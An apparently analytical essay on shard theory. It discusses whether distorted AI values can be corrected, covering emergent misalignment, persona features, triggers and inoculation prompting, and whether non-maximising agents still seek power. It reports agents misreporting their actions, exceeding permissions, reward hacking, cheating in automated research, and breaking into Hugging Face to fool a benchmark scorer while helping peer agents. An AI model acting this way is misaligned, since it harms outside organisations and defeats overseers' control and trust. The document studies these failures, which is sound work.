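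This describes a goal that would make an agent accept updates, but designers would still have to get a trained network to adopt it. An agent made of shards would have to learn to want correction through reinforcement, as it learns any other value.

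## Whether a distorted value can be corrected in time

The usual way to correct an AI system is to train it some more. Wei Dai asked how anyone could fix a distorted value before the agent becomes reflectively stable. For that to happen, four things have to go right:

- The distortion has to show before it does serious harm.
- Training has to be able to reach it.
- The correction has to hold in situations that the training didn't cover.
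- All of this has to happen before the agent can resist.

If a pupil who cares about marks instead of learning never gets a chance to cheat, her teachers won't notice anything wrong. If they do notice, they may give her a talk about effort that doesn't change her concern for marks. If she stops cheating, she may stop only in front of the teacher who caught her. And if nobody gets through to her until she is forty and has won many prizes, she may not want to change.

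### Three corrections that look alike

Suppose a teacher catches the pupil copying from her neighbour in a class test. Correcting her could remove her concern for marks, outweigh it with a stronger concern for honesty, or limit the situations in which her concern for marks affects her behaviour.

Suppose copying scores 6 on her concern for marks and −4 on her honesty, while honest work scores 0 on both. Under the addition rule for bids, she will most likely copy whenever the weighted total for copying is above 0. Both concerns have a weight of 1 in a class test. In the final exam, held in a different hall, the weight of marks rises to 2.

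| Correction | Total for copying, class test | Total for copying, final exam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 |
| Removes the concern for marks | −4 | −4 |
| Doubles the weight of honesty | −2 | 4 |
| Silences the concern for marks in class only | −4 | 8 |

A teacher who sees only class tests will think that all three corrections worked, but after two of them the pupil will most likely copy in the final exam. Outweighing would also work in the exam if the weight of honesty rose above 3. But to aim for that, the teacher would have to know how much more the pupil will care about marks in the exam than in class.

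### Turner's optimism and Steiner's reply

Turner's diamond story suggests that trainers can correct most distortions early, before the system can fake the values they want. He also thinks that small mistakes in the rewards do little damage. If a trainer accidentally rewards the system when no diamond is nearby, this might slightly strengthen a habit such as turning round near walls. That doesn't matter much as long as diamonds earn most of the rewards, because the system needs a strong diamond shard but can have other shards too. Turner expects the desired value to weaken smoothly as such mistakes become more common, unless its shard is so weak that it never connects to the system's planning, or never forms at all.

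Experiments on small systems may also show how the early training of much larger ones will go. Turner thinks so because image-recognition networks with different designs tend to learn the same examples in roughly the same order. This may not hold for values, since acquiring them is very different from learning to recognise images.

Distortions usually have a more regular cause than a random slip of the hand. If trainers reward answers that merely sound honest, they will strengthen the same wrong shard every time, and more rewards of that kind will not correct it. Turner's argument also fits the robot in his story better than it fits a language model, which has usually been trained on a good deal of text about how developers train language models before it receives its first reward. It is less clear whether a model can use that information so early.

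Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, objected that the account leaves open which training produces which values. If the training tasks are all simple, the system can learn rules of thumb that never refer to people. If the tasks get harder too quickly, learning may fail, or the system may pick up rules that are better than nothing but aren't what the trainers intended. Steiner asked whether there is a range of difficulty in between where the system learns more or less the right thing, and how anyone would know they had found it.

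Turner doubted that the possibilities form one good range between two bad ones. He thought it quite plausible that the obvious methods would work, because values form so robustly. Steiner asked how anyone would learn that. Turner answered that it could be true without anyone knowing it, but agreed that people would need more information to be confident.

Steiner accepted this distinction but still didn't think developers could simply go ahead. A process is robust only to some range of choices, and developers who think about the problem in the wrong terms may choose outside that range without realising it. Each choice lowers the chance of success. If there are ten choices and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of being good enough, the chance that all ten are is about 35 per cent.

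This criticism of the plan seems right, though it doesn't show that the plan would fail. The two also agree on what would help. Turner had already suggested training agents on different sequences of tasks in fairly simple environments, such as video games, and trying to predict how each agent will behave in a new environment. Most relevant experiments since then have used language models instead.

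### A fault that showed before release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests, the model gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to exceed its permissions without checking back.

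Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model was less prone to what OpenAI calls model laziness, or stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

This looks a lot like a distorted value. Users nearly always want an agent to finish the job, so a strong drive to finish matches what they want until the next step needs their permission. But nothing OpenAI has said shows that the two changes shared a cause, or that anything like a separate shard produced them.

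OpenAI didn't yet know the cause either when it announced its decision. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* describes OpenAI's plan to look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. Such rewards could remove the fault, or only outweigh or narrow it. For example, an agent rewarded for asking before it uses a file-sharing service might learn to ask only about file sharing.

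The tests caught this fault before the public could use the model, but a fault can do harm before release. Engadget reports that other OpenAI agents had already escaped their test environments and broken into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face and Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI also found more than 50 cases of its agents posting users' images to photo-sharing websites. When a system can act on the outside world during training and testing, developers need to find a distortion well before launch to prevent this kind of harm.

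### How few examples undid a bad lesson

To study repair under controlled conditions, researchers need a distortion whose origin they know. Jan Betley and colleagues produced one in 2025 by training GPT-4o to answer requests for Python code with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

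Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that 20 per cent of the model's answers to their test questions were misaligned. The figure rose to 65 per cent when the prompts resembled the coding tasks.

This sudden change of character is harder to reconcile with shard theory than a narrow habit of writing bad code would be. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation inside the model. They first showed that the effect also occurs outside code. Training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice about health, law or car maintenance produced it, and so did rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers.

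They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks up a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training and turned each one up in the original model to see its effect. They found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named the toxic persona, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the models that had become misaligned.

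Their explanation is that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trained on. Insecure code is more likely to come from a malicious character than from a helpful assistant, so training on it strengthened the malicious character, including its other habits. In shard terms, the training mostly strengthened an influence that already existed.

Two later papers support this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant activity pattern in a model before it has had any bad training, so the pattern can't simply be a product of that training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. By adjusting a single feature, they could raise a well-behaved model's misalignment rate to as much as 62 per cent, or bring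 a misaligned model back to nearly its original rate. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

The repair took surprisingly little training. Wang and colleagues retrained the model that had learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code, this time using secure code. After 35 small steps, only 0.1 per cent of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. The paper is inconsistent about how many examples those steps used, giving 120 in one place and 200 in another. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned.

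The repaired model that had trained on health advice had stopped behaving like a villain in general, but it was still more likely than the other to write insecure code, the original problem. In a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour also hadn't fully returned to their earlier levels after 180 steps.

Wang and colleagues say their result covers only this kind of misalignment. They are right to be cautious, because the bad training was brief and the model had behaved well until shortly before the repair. A value that develops throughout training, alongside the system's capabilities, may be much harder to undo.

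Their features may be more useful for finding a distortion than for fixing one. When only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was clearly more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. The score began to rise only when bad examples made up 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, although that model scored zero on the same test.

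But the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and they had a copy of the model from just before it went wrong. OpenAI didn't have these advantages with GPT-6.1 Astra, whose training was far longer and more varied.

### Which stage of training sets a value

Developers usually train a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict a huge amount of text (pre-training), then to imitate good answers, and then to recognize which of two answers people prefer. A correction at a later stage may fail to change a value that an earlier stage has set.

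Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through the two later stages of training. At many points along the way, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer's stance on the topic as supportive, opposed or neutral.

Imitation changed the models' answers a lot, and early in training. When one model imitated replies from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first 9 per cent of the training steps. The same model became more supportive of immigration when it imitated Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers. The models learned the most common stance in each collection, although nobody had designed either to teach political views.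 Of the relevant replies, 72 per cent were neutral in WildChat and 67 per cent were supportive in Alpaca.

Later preference training changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call its effect minimal, which slightly understates it, since one method raised support for action on climate change by 0.27. They attribute the small effect to standard preference datasets, where the preferred and rejected answers differ mainly in style and hardly at all in values.

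To test this, they made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. One method now raised support for immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answers were preferred. When the opposing answers were preferred, it moved the model only part of the way. Another method still had almost no effect, probably because it penalises a model for departing from its starting point.

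So a correction needs examples in which the distorted value and the intended one lead to different answers. If two pupils both copied their homework, praising the neater copy does nothing to discourage copying. But the experiment measured opinions in single answers from fairly small models, and an opinion about immigration may be easier to shift than whatever guides an agent through a long task.

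The earliest stage of training may be the hardest to correct. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares a language model to a spring that tends to return to the shape pre-training gave it. The researchers saved three versions of a model as it learned from examples of good answers, then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Moving a model back toward an earlier version was easier in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only very slightly.

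Another experiment trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster. Their safety then levelled off, presumably because they were close to their pre-trained behaviour. Larger models and models with more pre-training reverted more strongly.

Ji and colleagues also offer a theory. If a model has learned from a dataset of size $|D_i|$, and a little further training worsens its fit to that dataset by $\Delta_i$, then

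$$|D_i| \cdot \Delta_i \approx \text{constant}$$

across the datasets. If pre-training used 10,000 times as much data as the safety training, the same disturbance should damage the safety training roughly 10,000 times as much. The proof treats a model as compressing all its data at once and assumes a particular distribution for that data. Real training happens in stages, so the equation is more of an analogy than a forecast.

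The word "resist" in the paper's title can also mislead, because these models weren't protecting their goals. A network can revert to its earlier behavior without understanding its own values.

The different origins of the two distortions could explain why their result differs from the easy repair of GPT-4o. GPT-4o was trained on a small amount of insecure code late in its development, so undoing that training returned it to behavior established by much more training. A distortion from pre-training would itself have the larger amount of training behind it. The comparison is loose because GPT-4o returned to being a polite assistant, which is partly a product of training after pre-training.

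### Whether a correction holds elsewhere

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether several remedies for emergent misalignment still work when a question resembles the bad training data. They tried mixing the bad examples with good ones, training the model on good conversations afterwards, and giving the model an innocent reason for the bad examples, such as a teacher who needs insecure code for a lesson.

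| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code with an innocent reason | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

The cue in the first two rows was an instruction to write the answer as a piece of Python text, and in the last row it was a note about preparing a class. The questions had nothing to do with code. The remedies had narrowed the contexts in which the model misbehaved, but when a cue triggered the misalignment, it was as broad as before.

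The cue can be ordinary. In another experiment, a fifth of the recipes in the training data were for fish and contained poison, and the rest were harmless. After this training, 8.7 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none of its answers to someone bored on a road trip.

Training on good conversations afterwards is the closest of these to what Dai asked about, and it did best by far. The rate with the cue was low, at 0.41 per cent, and came mostly from two of the eight questions, but it was about ten times the rate without the cue. Someone who didn't know about the insecure code would have had no reason to try that cue.

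The innocent reasons are an example of a wider technique called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that they want the bad behaviour, so that it doesn't have to become a bad character to produce it. This can leave a trigger that brings the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples and an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without the instruction, most of the trained models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler, but with it they nearly always did. Many also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

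Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid found something similar in a more realistic setting in November 2025. Their models had learned to exploit flaws in how tasks were scored, known as reward hacking, and had become misaligned in other ways too. Dubiński and colleagues report that safety training with chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on tests where the model acted as an agent. Inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent.

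Inoculation may have worked better there because the models learned from their own attempts and reasoned before answering. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, both reduced the effect of the trigger. After GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions, 21.6 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the trigger was present if the training examples came from another model, and 11.6 per cent if they came from GPT-4.1 itself. For DeepSeek-V3.1, adding written reasoning to the examples helped reduce the figure from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent.

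Shard theory would explain most of this, because reinforcement has little effect on a shard that isn't active. If the villainous persona appears mainly in coding contexts, training on 10,000 friendly conversations about other things will mostly leave it unchanged. Correction would work better during coding tasks, when the persona is active.

### Corrections by automated researchers

One way to cover more contexts is to require a correction to work on several different tests at once. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for such corrections. Five copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. They read the literature, proposed a training method, and tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes.

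Each fault had three to five tests, and a separate program measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved on each:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}.$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The program took the geometric mean of the results, so a method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored zero overall. An ordinary average would have given it 60 per cent. The program also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

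For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the agents selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they usually worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents had only one test to improve on, the gains didn't carry over. This is fairly good evidence that varied tests lead to broader corrections.

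The agents also beat 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. But the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

The researchers caught the agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, for instance by building training data to imitate the tests or by hiding a step that broke the rules. They excluded these runs, but any cheating they missed would remain in the results.

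People had already described all ten faults and built tests for them. Someone who had never thought of fishing trips wouldn't have included one in the tests, and neither the agents nor the unseen test would have made up for that omission.

### Whether corrected behaviour shows a corrected value

In most of these experiments, better behaviour was weak evidence that the value behind it had changed. The repaired models passed the usual tests, but some failed when the question contained a hint of Python or the sea. The evidence suggests that fine-tuning usually outweighs or narrows a distortion rather than removing it. Removing it completely might not be desirable, since a model with no trace of a villain in it would presumably write duller fiction.

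To find out which kind of correction has taken place, a developer can test the model in contexts like those that produced the fault. This requires a record of the training data and some idea of which part caused the fault. The developer can also look inside the model, as Wang and colleagues did. If a harmful feature is as active as before while the model behaves well, something else is probably suppressing its effect. But a feature may be inactive only because nothing in the test activated it, so this check needs varied contexts too.

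The developer could also train a copy of the repaired model on a few bad examples and see how quickly the fault returns. If the fault originally took 6,000 examples to produce and comes back after 100, it was probably still present in the repaired model. Ji and colleagues' results suggest another possible explanation, since even thorough safety training can wear off quickly if it runs against pre-training. Either way, the developer would be right not to rely on the repair.

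All of these checks become less reliable if a system can recognise them and conceal its values from its overseers.

A correction that only outweighs or narrows a distorted value can still be useful. If a pupil stops cheating in class but still cheats in exams, the teacher has made some progress and may have enough time to discover the remaining cheating. A partial correction is riskier in an agent that will later reflect on its values, because reflection is itself a new context. A distorted value that had no effect in any test could become active during reflection, and if the agent then settled on its values, the distorted one would be among them.

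None of these experiments tested whether a correction can come before the agent resists. The researchers could change the models at any time, and the models had no opportunity to refuse. The experiments do suggest that training itself takes little of the time available for a correction. Wang and colleagues needed at most a couple of hundred examples, and Chen and colleagues' agents had at most two days to find a method. In a further trial, an automated researcher used about 2,400 examples to bring an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released model's scores on the ten faults.

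Most of the time it takes to correct a distorted value will probably go into noticing the fault and working out what it is. OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems before the company knew what they were doing, and with GPT-6.1 Astra it knew the symptoms but not the cause. If an agent becomes able to protect its values before the fault is found and corrected, it will protect the distorted one too.

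## Whether an agent that maximises nothing is still dangerous

A distorted value that nobody corrects in time might do less harm if the agent never pursues it to the limit. This is part of the appeal of agents made of shards. A woman who takes the first flat that is dry, quiet and affordable is a non-maximising agent. She isn't trying to get as much as possible of anything, so she is unlikely to have a neighbour evicted to get a slightly better view.

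Dai was still worried. An agent like this could turn into a maximiser later, or it could seek power over people without becoming one. It could also do neither and still waste most of the future's potential. These worries need separate arguments, because answering one may not answer the other two.

### Whether losses would turn it into a maximiser

The best-known reason to expect an agent to become a maximiser is the money pump, a series of trades that makes an agent pay for something it could have kept for free. Suppose a man prefers Lisbon to Rome, Rome to Vienna, and Vienna to Lisbon. He has a ticket to Lisbon and pays €10 to swap it for one to Vienna. He then pays €10 to swap Vienna for Rome, and another €10 to swap Rome for Lisbon. He ends up with his original ticket and €30 less. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) counts such a loss against a person's preferences only if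 the person knew in advance what decisions he would face.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent acts like an expected utility maximiser exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes Lisbon at least as much as Rome, and Rome at least as much as Vienna, it likes Lisbon at least as much as Vienna.
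- Independence: if it prefers Lisbon to Rome, it also prefers a half chance of Lisbon to a half chance of Rome, as long as the other half of the gamble is the same.
- Continuity: if it prefers Lisbon to Rome and Rome to a car crash, it will accept some small enough risk of a crash to get Lisbon instead of Rome.

The exploitation argument that Bales examines works only if every agent that breaks one of these conditions can be money-pumped. Writers on AI risk have often claimed that "coherence theorems" prove this. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none of them proves it.

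Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, doesn't involve losses. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs. Someone who thinks rain is 70 per cent likely and no rain 50 per cent likely will accept bets that are bound to lose her money, whatever she wants. The complete class theorem connects maximising expected utility with avoiding choices that are worse in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

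Thornley thinks completeness is the weak point. Suppose a woman can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and she doesn't prefer either. If she were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two pots of ten dollars would make her prefer that pot. But she may still have no preference after the dollar is added. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

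Someone could try to exploit the gap in the woman's preferences. She has the egg and a dollar, and swaps them for the album because she doesn't prefer what she has. Later she swaps the album for the egg alone, for the same reason, and is a dollar worse off. She can avoid this by never choosing anything she likes less than something she has already turned down. She has turned down the egg with a dollar, so she refuses the egg without one and keeps the album.

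The rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it thinks ahead. Such an agent gives something up only when at least one later option isn't worse than anything it could have had instead, so it always has an acceptable option left. One commenter replied that he would complete a money pump by swapping goods the agent couldn't compare, in whichever direction he needed. The rule prevents this too, because the agent would refuse the swap that left it worse off than before.

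An agent made of shards may well have many such gaps, as the pizza committee with vetoes did. But following the rule takes memory and foresight, which reflexes lack, so a simple agent of this kind could lose its dollar. Losing it wouldn't make the agent a maximiser. A man can join a gym every January and cancel every March for decades. His preferences will change only if something penalises the loss, or if he notices it and can act on it.

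Bales found a similar problem with continuity. Suppose an agent will pay a penny to avoid any risk of some disaster, whether one in ten or one in a billion. The agent violates continuity and seems foolish, but it gets a little safety for its penny, so it hasn't suffered a guaranteed loss. In Riley Harris's summary of the paper, Bales rejects three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what agents that maximise expected utility will do.

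Rohin Shah had already questioned the last of these claims in 2018, using the example of a robot that only twitches. A utility function can assign 1 to every history of the world in which the robot makes exactly the twitches it does make, and 0 to every other history. The robot maximises the expected value of this function, although nobody would say that it has a goal. Any behaviour fits some utility function, so coherence alone can't show that an agent will be dangerous.

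Katja Grace (2021), who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied that coherence matters if it makes some kinds of behaviour more likely than others, even if it rules none out. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. If this creature becomes coherent, it will probably come to value a red ball at about twelve blue ones. It is much less likely to acquire a desire for one exact sequence of red and blue balls. An agent that became coherent would then resemble its earlier self, with fewer conflicts.

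Shah accepts the argument for agents that already care about fairly simple things, but he objects that this assumes goals from the start. Agents made of shards do care about things such as juice and diamonds, so his objection is less reassuring about them than about a twitching robot.

### Why Turner calls it a mild statement

Turner also expects many shard-based minds to end up as expected utility optimisers, but his reason is that their shards would agree to stop interfering with each other. This seems a better reason than the threat of money pumps, because it doesn't require a clever trader to exploit the agent.

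He calls this "a somewhat mild statement" because he sees a utility function as a measure that an agent makes for its own use. A couple may draw up a budget to stop quarrelling about money, but they would change it if it required them to sell their dog. Similarly, an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds would reject a utility function if it foresaw that following the function would fill the universe with tiny objects that barely count as either.

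Dai agreed that an agent would reject a utility function whose results it could foresee and disliked. But a function that suits the agent may not suit people, because the agent's shards and their relative strengths won't exactly match anyone's values. Competition might also force such agents to become more like maximisers before they are ready, or to build successors that are more competitive and riskier. Dai compared this to people's difficulty in stopping their own AI arms race.

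Turner's reassurance also depends on how much the agent can foresee and whether it can change its mind. The couple can correct their budget the first time it leads to a silly result, but an agent that has rewritten itself to follow one utility function may have removed the shards that would have led it to correct a similar mistake.

### Seeking power without maximising

Suppose an AI system has to keep a hospital pharmacy stocked all winter and has a 99% chance of succeeding. It could raise the chance to 99.9% by taking control of its suppliers' ordering systems, but this would leave other hospitals short. Three agents with different values would treat this choice differently.

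| Agent | Score without control | Score with control | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the chance of success | 0.99 | 0.999 | Takes control |
| Is content with a chance of 0.95 | Good enough | Good enough | No preference |
| Has a shard that counts the harm as 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.979 | Refuses |

The maximiser takes control for a gain of only 0.009 because nothing else matters to it. The agent that is content with 0.95 is a satisficer, the economist Herbert Simon's term for someone who looks for an option that is good enough. It has no preference between taking control and not taking it, so it may still take control. If it tossed a coin each time it faced a choice like this, the probability that it would take control at least once in ten choices would be 99.9 per cent.

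A further problem is that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser, as Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). He imagined a satisficer that wants an expected total of nine paperclips, and so is content once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. If it can rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser is one way to reach that target, and may be the easiest, because the maximiser will then work out the rest of the plan. Nothing in the satisficer's values counts against this change, although the argument doesn't show that every satisficer will make it. One with a simple task and an obvious way to do it has no need to.

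The agent with the extra shard is safer than the satisficer because it has a reason to refuse control. But it refuses only while the gain from control is smaller than the amount the shard subtracts for harm. If a strike cut its chance of success without control to 0.97, taking control would raise that chance by 0.029, which is more than the 0.02 the shard subtracts. The shard could also be less active than usual, perhaps because nobody has mentioned the other hospitals. At 40 per cent of its normal strength, it subtracts only 0.008, and the agent takes control even without a strike.

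Jessica Taylor proposed a design with a firmer limit in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a source of fairly safe plans, such as the plans people would ordinarily make. It ranks them and then picks one at random from the best few per cent. If the average harm of a plan from that source is $C$, and the agent picks from the top fraction $q$, its expected harm is at most

$$\frac{C}{q}.$$

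Suppose one human plan in a million is catastrophic and the quantilizer picks from the top 1 per cent. Even if all the catastrophic plans are in that group, they make up only one in 10,000 of the plans there. A maximiser has no such limit, since the plan it ranks highest could be catastrophic.

The limit applies to each decision separately, so over 10,000 independent decisions the chance of at least one catastrophe could reach 63 per cent. The protection also depends on the source of plans. If people would often solve a problem by building a powerful maximiser, a quantilizer that imitates them might do so too. Adding up shards' bids doesn't provide even this much protection, because a high enough total can make one plan almost certain to be chosen, however rarely a person would have thought of it.

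In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli looked for what these kinds of agent have in common. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing its settings, such as which outcomes it values, changes which outcomes it brings about. They proved that when one choice leaves sufficiently more outcomes open than another, many retargetable decision-makers will favour that choice under most settings. The result covers expected utility maximisers, but also some satisficers and agents that merely tend to pick better outcomes.

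Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it reach any of three others. It ranks the four outcomes and picks at random between its top two. In 12 of the 24 possible rankings, being switched off isn't in the top two, so the agent always stays on. In the other 12, it switches itself off half the time. No ranking makes it more likely to switch itself off than to stay on.

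The result is a count of possible settings, but developers don't choose an agent's settings at random. They want an agent that lets people switch it off, and they may be able to train one even if such agents are rare among possible agents. "Power" here also means little more than keeping options open, so a family that keeps some savings in a current account would count as seeking power.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) what an intelligent agent would do if its desires were random. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, to preserve its desires, and to prefer choices that gave it more choices later. But he found no such tendency to seek the other things Bostrom expects almost any agent to want, such as more resources. He concluded that his findings give at most weak support to a prediction of catastrophe.

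Christian Tarsney reached a somewhat different conclusion in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He thinks there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts very much, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know what the agent wants. For example, ten million pounds is more useful than a seat in parliament to someone who wants to build a telescope, but less useful to someone who wants to change the divorce laws. Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power, since such power would help with almost any goal.

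For an agent made of shards, this suggests that its particular values matter most while its power is limited. The pharmacy agent might ignore a chance to control the local bus company, because that would do nothing for its stock of medicines. But if it could control everything, it wouldn't have to work out which parts were useful.

### A break-in with a modest motive

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examine the incident. About 700 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

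The agents' apparent motive was surprisingly small. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of an unintended fault in the benchmark. They still wanted a passing score, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks. They joined in because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

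The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them, so they attacked another company to get around that check. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's version of the test included no such check.

This motive doesn't require a goal that extends beyond the test. A student could break into a school office to see how examiners award marks without having any long-term plans. The case also shows a weakness in the idea of a satisficer, an agent that stops when things are good enough. A satisficer stops only once it reaches its threshold, and the agents with impossible tasks had no honest way to reach theirs.

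It is harder to say whether the agents were maximising anything. Some of them risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. In shard terms, a drive to pass and a willingness to help may have outweighed a concern about permission. But an agent that wanted the highest total score for the group might have behaved much the same way.

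The investigators had only six days, and they relied on AI agents, which are often unreliable, to analyse much of the material. They couldn't ask the main model involved any new questions, and they didn't examine whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse in other circumstances. Their findings are good evidence that agents can do serious harm for the sake of a small goal, but they don't show that such agents would take over the world.

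### What a share of the future would be worth

An agent might end up in charge of a great deal without seizing it, because people might gradually hand over more of their affairs. Dai's worry about waste applies here too. If human values eventually receive 30 per cent of all the resources within reach and the agent's other shards receive the rest, how much people lose depends on how value grows with resources.

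| How value grows | Share of the possible value that people keep |
|---|---|
| In proportion to resources | 30% |
| With the square root of resources | 55% |
| With the logarithm of the number of stars, out of 10²⁰ | 97% |
| Not at all beyond 1% of resources | 100% |

Someone who thinks that twice as many happy lives are twice as good will probably accept the proportional view. On that view, people lose 70 per cent of what the future could have held, which is an existential catastrophe in Dai's sense even if nobody dies. If value instead grows with the square root of resources, four times the resources only doubles the value, and people lose 45 per cent. If it grows with the logarithm, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value, and one star in a million would be enough to keep 70 per cent. Udell's hope for even a small fraction would then be quite reasonable.

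People disagree about which of these views is right, and many would want to mix them. A woman might care about her own town, which a few more galaxies wouldn't help, and also think it would be better if more people had lives like hers. If half of what she values grows in proportion to resources and the other half needs only 1 per cent of them, a 30 per cent share keeps 65 per cent of the value.

These figures assume that what happens to the other 70 per cent is neither good nor bad for people, but it could be bad. If the agent used another 30 per cent for something as bad as the human share was good, such as creating minds that suffer, the two would cancel out on the proportional view.

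A non-maximising agent could also waste resources by guarding them without using them. A caretaker might, out of habit, keep everybody out of a large empty house that he has no wish to live in or let. An AI system with a strong habit of guarding what it controls, and no interest in using it, could do the same with most of the universe. This answers Dai's question about how an agent that never maximises anything could still cause a catastrophe. The danger depends on the habit of control, because an agent that left those resources to people wouldn't deprive them of anything.

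### Whether nearly right values are good enough

It is also optimistic to assume that human values would have a guaranteed share, because a distorted shard would use that share for something that only resembles them. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that leaving out a single part of human values could remove almost everything worthwhile from the future. In his example, an agent that had every other human value but never got bored might find the best possible experience and repeat it for ever.

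Searching hard for the best plan can make small mistakes larger, because the more plans an agent compares, the more it selects for errors in its own judgement. Suppose the plans are all equally good, and the agent's estimate of each one is off by a random amount, typically about 1 point. The plan with the highest estimate will seem better than it is by about 1.5 points on average if the agent compares 10 plans, 3.2 points if it compares 1,000, and 4.9 points if it compares a million. This effect is called the optimiser's curse.

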